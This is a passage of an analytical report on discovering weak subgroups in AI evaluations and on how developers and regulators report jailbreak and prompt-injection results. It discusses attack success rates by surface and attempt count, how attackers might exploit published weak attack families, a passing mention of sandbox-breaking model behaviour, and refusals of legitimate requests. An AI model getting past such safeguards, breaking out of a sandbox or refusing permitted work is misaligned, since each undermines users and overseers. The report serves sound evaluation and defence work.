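| All | 0.87 | |

In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless after treatment. The model had probably learned to recognise drains as well as collapsed lungs, and recognising drains doesn't help find new cases.

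The radiologist found this group by reading errors, which can reveal patterns nobody expected. But the reader has to notice them, and a rare group produces few errors. Experts can instead list and label more subsets before testing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip fracture model and found that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Listing subsets in advance works only for those the experts think of. Two automated methods depend less on what people notice: searching combinations of recorded attributes, and clustering.

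### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

An attribute search turns the information recorded about each test case into conditions, such as "in English" or "longer than 500 words". It calculates the error rate for each condition, then for combinations of two, three or more, and lists the worst groups above some minimum size. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that the search needs cases the model did not train on, because a model often gets nearly all of its training cases right.

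As an example, take a detector that faces 400 prompt injections, with the language and location of each on record. The table gives the number missed:

| | In an email | On a web page | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Other languages | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| All | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |

The detector misses a quarter of the attacks in two of the four combinations of language and location, but breaking the results down by language or location alone shows no gap.

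Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme case. Half of a population is Black and half white, and half of each race are men. A classifier accepts every Black man and white woman and rejects every Black woman and white man. It passes a fairness check on either attribute alone because it accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each gender. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) found a similar problem in real data. On three of four datasets, models trained to be fair on single attributes were much less fair to groups defined by combinations of attributes than models trained to be fair to those groups.

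### Why nobody can check every combination

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵈ ways to choose which ones a group's members must have, or about a million for 20 attributes. If groups can also be defined by attributes their members must lack, there are 3ᵈ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 attributes.

According to Kearns and colleagues, the amount of data is not the main obstacle, because the sample needed grows only in proportion to d. This holds partly because they multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so even a large gap in a small group scores low. In the example with five attack families, family 5 had 2% of the attacks and a detection rate 84 points below the pooled rate. It would score about 0.017 on this measure, the same as a 3.4-point gap affecting half of all attacks. A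 security tester would need a measure that gives small groups more weight, and would therefore need more data.

The main obstacle is computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, even for groups with simple definitions. Ordinary machine learning methods often find such groups in practice, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist.

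The search also has to be limited to groups that can be described without referring to the errors. Otherwise every imperfect classifier would have a group with 0% accuracy, namely the cases it got wrong.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by ruling out many combinations at once. In the example with 400 injections, suppose the tester only wants groups of at least 50 attacks, and the search has already found one with a 70% miss rate. The detector missed 30 English attacks, so no group of 50 or more English attacks can have a miss rate above 60%. The search can therefore skip every combination that includes English. SubROC applies this reasoning to AUROC. On the largest dataset, it cut one search from about 20 hours to about 12 minutes.

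### How many of the groups found hold up

A search through thousands of groups will find some that look bad by chance, so Siegl and colleagues checked theirs on fresh data. They split each of eight datasets into four equal parts, for training a model, searching for groups, checking the groups found, and a final evaluation. Each search returned up to 100 groups. A group survived the check if its AUROC was unusually low compared with 1,000 random sets of cases of the same size and mix of outcomes, after correction for multiple comparisons:

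| Dataset | Cases | Groups found | Groups that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 199,523 | 100 | 99 |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 100 | 77 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 100 | 22 |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | 100 | 38 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 100 | 0 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5 | 0 |
| Credit approval | 690 | 41 | 0 |

No group survived in any of the four smallest datasets. The mushroom model made almost no errors, so there was little to find. In the other three datasets, the samples were probably too small to confirm even a real weakness.

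The results also depended on how the search ranked groups. When it ranked them by AUROC alone on the Adult data, the worst group was 20 people aged 30 to 33 who had a vocational degree and did not live with family. Its AUROC was zero, but 19 of the 20 were in the same income class, so that value depended entirely on the model's score for one person. None of the top five groups passed the check.

Siegl and colleagues then gave more weight to groups that were large and evenly split between the two outcomes. This put the 5,280 married people at the top of the list, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.83 for everyone. Husbands and wives were also in the top five as separate groups, so the list contained fewer than five distinct weaknesses. The gap may exist because income is harder to predict for married people from the recorded data, rather than because of a flaw in the model.

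### Clustering the model's internal representations

An attribute search could not have found the collapsed lungs without drains, because the data did not record drains. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that early search tools relied on recorded attributes, and that later ones used clustering because the relevant attribute may be missing. A neural network converts each case into a long list of numbers, and cases that the network treats as similar get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups the cases with similar lists. The tester compares the groups' error rates and looks for what the cases in the worst group have in common.

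The simplest common algorithm, k-means, can be followed by hand if each case has only one number. Suppose six attacks have the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and the tester asks for two groups with starting centres at 1 and 2:

1. Each attack joins the nearer centre. The first group contains only the attack at 1, and the second contains the other five.
2. Each centre moves to the mean of its group, which gives 1 and 8.2.
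3. The attacks at 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch groups.
4. The centres move to 2 and 12. No attack switches after that, so the algorithm stops.

If the detector caught the first three attacks and missed the other three, the tester would read the misses and might find that all are poems.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means to cluster the images of collapsed lungs. A drain appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with more errors and 84% of those in the cluster with fewer, a difference that a person comparing the two would probably notice. On a set of bone X-rays, k-means did not separate the subsets that a radiologist had labelled. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

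Clustering can only find differences that the network represents. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. Those differences can still reduce accuracy, but the clusters may miss them.

Clusters also have no names. *HiBug2* (2025) instead first generates descriptive tags for the images and then searches combinations of tags. Every group then has a description, but the search would miss a weakness that no tag describes.

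### Two tests of clustering on medical images

The skin-lesion group with 5% accuracy came from a March 2025 study in which Bissoto and colleagues sorted images into 15 clusters, using the tested model's predictions and a second network's representation of each image. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. The model was right about only about 37 of the 738, so most of its errors must have been false alarms, with at least 680 benign lesions called malignant.

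To test the method on a known weakness, they also planted one in a chest X-ray model. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to training images, mostly of patients with the disease, so the model learned to rely on both marks. Breaking down the results by vertical lines alone missed most of the resulting gap. Clustering found groups whose accuracy matched the true figures, without using labels for either mark.

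In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that detects enlarged hearts. They grouped 22,263 X-rays into 15 clusters, then assigned 22,281 new X-rays to those clusters. On the new images, 11 of the 15 clusters differed significantly from the remaining images in accuracy, 10 in false-positive rate, 7 in detection rate and only 1 in AUROC. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded attributes such as age and sex.

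The 11 clusters were not necessarily all failing groups, since only five had an accuracy below the overall 87%. But a cluster with high accuracy could still have a serious weakness. In one with 91% accuracy, the model caught only 15% of the enlarged hearts.

In the worst cluster, the model caught 98% of enlarged hearts but wrongly flagged 98% of the other patients. This is partly because the clustering used the model's predictions. At a fixed threshold, any group of high-scoring images will have a high detection rate and many false alarms. The pattern also appeared in new images, so it is stable, but these patients may have nothing in common besides high scores. The researchers found no recorded attribute that explained the pattern.

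They noticed that many patients in another cluster where the model performed poorly had pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2% (balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the condition). The test had only 200 images with pacemakers, so the improvement could be due to chance.

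The clusters also depended on the network used to represent the images. No cluster was linked to lung disease with a general-purpose network, but four were with a network trained on medical data. The two networks gave similar-sized performance gaps, so each set of 15 clusters is only one of many ways to divide the patients. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals can still use an unexplained cluster by sending patients who fall into it to a specialist.

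### From missed attacks to a tested attack family

The same approach could work for attack detectors. Evaluators would group the misses, name a candidate attack family, and test it on newly collected cases. Suppose a detector misses 60 of 1,000 attacks, and 18 of the misses form a cluster of poems. The misses alone can't show that poems are a weakness. If 400 of the 1,000 attacks were poems, the miss rate for poems would be 4.5%, below the overall 6%. If only 24 were poems, it would be 75%.

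The tester therefore needs a rule for what counts as a poem, and has to apply it to the attacks the detector caught as well. The new test should use poems from other writers, based on other harmful requests, and include harmless poems for comparison. Barocas and colleagues would call the clustering exploratory and the new test confirmatory.

Some errors follow rules simple enough for a computer to check. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) found that three text patterns matched 51.7% of the errors that one small model made when writing a specialised kind of code. One of the patterns, which looked for three commands that do not exist, matched 35.0% of the errors.

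Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested candidate error patterns on Claude Haiku 4.5. They used one half of each question set to select properties with unusually large gaps in error rate. A property counted as confirmed if the other half showed a gap in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points:

| Question set | Questions | Properties checked | Selected | Confirmed |
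|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built table look-ups | 160 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| MuSiQue, a public benchmark | 150 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| LongBench v2, a public benchmark | 115 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers had built a weakness into the first set. The model's error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of look-ups and 7.5% on the rest. Five of the six confirmed properties involved these long chains, so the six mostly reflect one weakness.

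On the two public benchmarks, the attribute-search tool SliceLine reported groups with error rates of 55% to 57% and 85% to 93%, although no individual property passed the check. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property had a gap of 36 points in the first half of the data and 5 in the second.

The method may have missed real weaknesses in the benchmarks because the samples were small. In simulations of samples this size, it confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it reached about 80% only when the gap was at least 36 points.

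No published study appears to have taken a guardrail's misses through all three steps. The closest is probably *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), which deals with classifying toxic comments. An algorithm picks comments for a person to check and uses the answers to learn which comments belong to a group. For one group, it reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, out of 12,504 available. But people had already defined groups such as comments about women or Christians, so the experiment shows how few labels an algorithm needs to recognise a known group, not whether it can find a new one.

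## What developers publish and what rules require

Developers of commercial language models seldom release results for individual test cases, so outsiders can rarely search a model's errors for groups on which it performs badly. Outsiders depend mostly on the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. System cards grew out of the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, but they also cover attacks and dangerous capabilities, and some are more than 200 pages long.

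### Breakdowns in OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides the results of its safety tests along several axes:

| Test | How OpenAI divides the results |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests based on real conversations | Category of harm |
| Requests from users under 18 | Six categories, such as self-harm and eating disorders |
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | Subject (biology, violence or cybersecurity), with 95% confidence intervals |
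| Jailbreaks over several turns | Number of attempts the attacker gets |
| Prompt injections | Direct (from the user) or indirect (in material the model reads) |

None of these axes separates techniques such as role-play and translation, so the refusal rate for biology combines every technique in the set. OpenAI does distinguish the attacks by source. Attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreaks, and half of the prompts in each subject came from a model whose output wasn't used in training. This is a harder test than some of OpenAI's earlier ones. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI tested prompt injection on examples split off from the training data, and warned that the results didn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

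The results look different as failure rates. The cybersecurity row comes from a separate article by OpenAI, which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Earlier success rate | GPT-6 Astra | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 96.23% | 99.79% | 3.77% to 0.21% |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% | 41% to 8.5% |
| Direct prompt injection | | 99.99% | Now 0.01% |

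Failures on indirect injection fell by a factor of 18, but they are still 21 times as common as failures on direct injection. A test with equal numbers of each would give a pooled failure rate of 0.11%, which is half the indirect injection rate that applies to an agent that reads other people's emails. GPT-5.6 had a similar pattern, with low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

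The comparison between models needs more care because, as OpenAI points out, the attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreaks to defeat past GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a different tenth of all prompts. If a test used only the prompts that defeated the first model, that model would refuse none of them and the second would refuse them all. If OpenAI built its cybersecurity set this way, part of the rise from 59% to 91.5% comes from the choice of prompts. The figures for Astra alone don't have this problem, although they describe the model without the classifiers that screen requests in the finished product.

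### Surface, attempts and safeguards in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic pays more attention to the surface, meaning the kind of software through which an attack reaches the model. VentureBeat reports that the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, divides prompt-injection results by surface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The table adds browser tests of two later models from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures are attack success rates:

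| Model | Surface | Size of test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0.93% | |

Averaging Opus 4.6's results for coding and desktop use at 200 attempts would give 39.3%. That figure would greatly overstate the risk for a company that uses the model only to write code, and greatly understate it for one that lets the model operate a desktop.

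If every test on the graphical interface had been equally easy to attack, attacks with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would have broken practically all of them within 200 attempts. About a fifth remained unbroken, so some situations must be much safer than others.

Opus 5 achieved its perfect score in the browser with Auto Mode on, a feature that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. If the 129 scenarios are independent, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%. Neither 3.7% nor 0.93% corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 129, so these are probably percentages of attempts, with several attempts per scenario. A reader who took them as percentages of scenarios could badly underestimate how many scenarios had a weakness.

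Comparisons between developers are harder still. OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 3.7% come from different attacks on different surfaces, so they can't be meaningfully compared. Outside benchmarks avoid this problem. On a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. But reliably distinguishing 2.0% from 2.8% would take roughly 5,700 independent cases per model, so the order of the last three models means little unless the number of cases is known.

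An earlier Gray Swan test gave much higher rates for Opus 4.5: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. Comparing Opus 4.5's 33.6% with Opus 5's 2.0% would show that injections had become 17 times less effective only if both tests used the same attacks.

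### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers publish less about false positives, and what they publish can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If there were no other categories, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks must have concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). The overall figure is therefore larger than the reduction a biologist would see.

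A count of blocks also combines correct blocks with mistaken ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but checking this claim would require a detection rate and a false-positive rate for each subject. One rate can improve while the other gets worse. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

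Reporting results by category helps developers find where scores have dropped. When the faster version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor on harmful requests, OpenAI traced some of the errors to faulty grading and the rest to a category it calls "illicit".

Scores can also fall after improving. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying it adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries because jailbreak resistance had regressed. A buyer who relied on the September card for GPT-6 Astra would have had the wrong figures for its successor.

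### Google's separate documents

Google DeepMind puts full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* says the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro is spread over a model card, a safety report and a methodology supplement, so a reader looking for one breakdown may have to search all three. A Google spokesperson told Fortune in 2025 that the company would publish a more complete safety report once per model family, so not every model gets one. A critic objected that a version tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from.

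The Gemini 3 Pro model card reports safety results separately for text, multiple languages and images. But it gives each result as a change from the previous model, so a one-point improvement could mean the failure rate fell from 2% to 1% or from 30% to 29%. It also combines all the languages into one result, so an improvement there could come entirely from one language, such as French.

### Reviews of published documentation

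Most developers publish far less than these three companies. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's Documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About three-quarters of the cards described the training, but only about 17% had a completed section on limitations and about 15% had one on evaluation. Liang and colleagues did not check whether the evaluation results included a breakdown, but cards with no results could not have included one. After they added detailed cards to 42 popular models, downloads rose, which suggests that better documentation may be in a developer's interest.

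The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven leading developers had published about whether their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It rated Anthropic's level of detail high and Google DeepMind's moderate, and found nothing from DeepSeek. According to the November edition, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones. A table that combined the two risks in one column would have hidden that gap.

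### Publishing the result of every case

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) proposed a more thorough remedy in *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI*, published in *Science*. They ask researchers to break results down by the features of the test cases that affect performance, and to publish the result for every case. Other researchers can then use the individual results to look for patterns the breakdowns missed, without paying to run the model again.

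Case results also answer questions that no table of rates can. Suppose two detectors face the same 500 attacks, and the first misses 20 and the second misses 30. The overlap between their misses could be complete or absent:

| | Complete overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 20 | 0 |
| Missed only by the first | 0 | 20 |
| Missed only by the second | 10 | 30 |
| Missed if an operator runs both | 20 | 0 |

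The published rates are 4% and 6% in both columns. With no overlap, running both detectors would stop every attack in the test, but with complete overlap the second would add nothing. The overlap also affects how strong the evidence is that the first detector is better. If the two were equally good, a split of 10 to 0 or more extreme (complete overlap) would happen about 0.2% of the time, and a split of 30 to 20 or more extreme (no overlap) about 20% of the time.

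Readers could also check the grading. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the new Claude model did slightly worse on some tests of harmful requests, and suspects that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. People outside Anthropic would need to read the model's answers to settle that.

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any safer. Conversations with real users may contain private information, and a working jailbreak is useful to attackers. Publishing only an identifier, a family label and a pass or fail for each case would avoid most of these problems. That would be enough to compare the two detectors, but not to check the grades.

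### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses performance by group only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific persons or groups on which it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for those persons or groups as well as the overall expected accuracy, without the qualifier "when appropriate". Providers must keep this documentation for the authorities but need not publish it. Neither provision specifies the groups, the number of cases or any intersectional breakdown.

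These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act is less specific about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but doesn't require a separate result for each. Article 13 requires providers to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A provider that knew its system failed against one attack family might therefore have to disclose the failure, but that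 is an interpretation, not an explicit rule.

Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them against attacks and document the results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. It requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also says that safeguards should withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking. The resulting reports naturally group results by type of harm, much as the companies' system cards do, and the code does not require them to group results by attack technique.

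The code partly meets what Burnell and colleagues want. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples can reveal a badly designed test, but they would usually miss an attack family that makes up 2% of the cases, since the chance of drawing at least one such case is only about 10%.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary for companies. It states that accuracy measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments", and it calls for organisations to evaluate and document fairness, security and resilience. A 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends measuring performance across demographic groups and testing resistance to attacks such as prompt injection.

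| Text | Results by group of people | Results by attack family |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, partly "when appropriate" | Not required |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Not specifically required | Not required, although developers must document attack tests |
| Code of practice | Not specifically required | Not required |
| NIST framework and supplement | Recommended | Not specifically recommended |

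None of these texts requires a separate error rate for each type of attack, as the biometric standard does for each type of fake. A developer could comply with all of them and publish only one pooled rate for jailbreaks.

### Whether to name the weak family

The main objection to a rule requiring public results by attack family is that attackers can read them too. How much the results would help depends on how much searching they save. Suppose exactly one of the 843 techniques and combinations that Waibl and colleagues tried gets past a detector, and the operator suspends an account after five flagged attempts. An attacker who tried them in random order would fail 421 times on average and lose about 84 accounts. The attacker would lose about six accounts if a published table narrowed the choice to a family of 60 techniques, and none if it identified the technique.

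Naming even a broad attack family that a system handles poorly helps attackers when each failed attempt sets them back, but secrecy protects very little when they can fail without consequence. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test it privately as often as they like, so a determined attacker could learn in a day anything a table of results by attack family would show. Buyers seldom do that testing, so they lose most when a developer withholds the table. Researchers lose too, because they can't repair a weakness they don't know about.

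Several organisations have settled on something in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, is public in a redacted form and has a section on the scope of the redactions. Other arrangements withhold different things:

| Arrangement | Who uses it | What the public doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish rates under code numbers | NIST, for some types of face spoof | The kind of attack behind a bad figure |
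| Publish rates but keep most test cases back | The organisers of LivDet-Face | The means to check the labels |
| Publish a redacted report | Anthropic | The redacted passages |
| Send a full report to a regulator and publish a summary where needed | Signatories of the EU code | The detailed results |
| Let outside experts test before release | Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and others, for Mythos 5.2 | Anything the testers must keep confidential |

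Code numbers are probably the least useful of these options to a buyer. For most detectors, publishing the names of the attack families but not the prompts seems better. The table would help buyers choose a detector and show researchers where to look, but an attacker would still have to write a working attack. Giving the full results to outside evaluators protects more information, but the public then has to trust the evaluators' judgement about what matters.

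A developer that waits to name an attack family until it has fixed the weakness needs a way to check that the fix works. OpenAI already tests new models against jailbreaks that it found in earlier rounds, which would serve that purpose. Attackers might still use the information against other companies' models, so the developer would need to warn those companies before naming the family.
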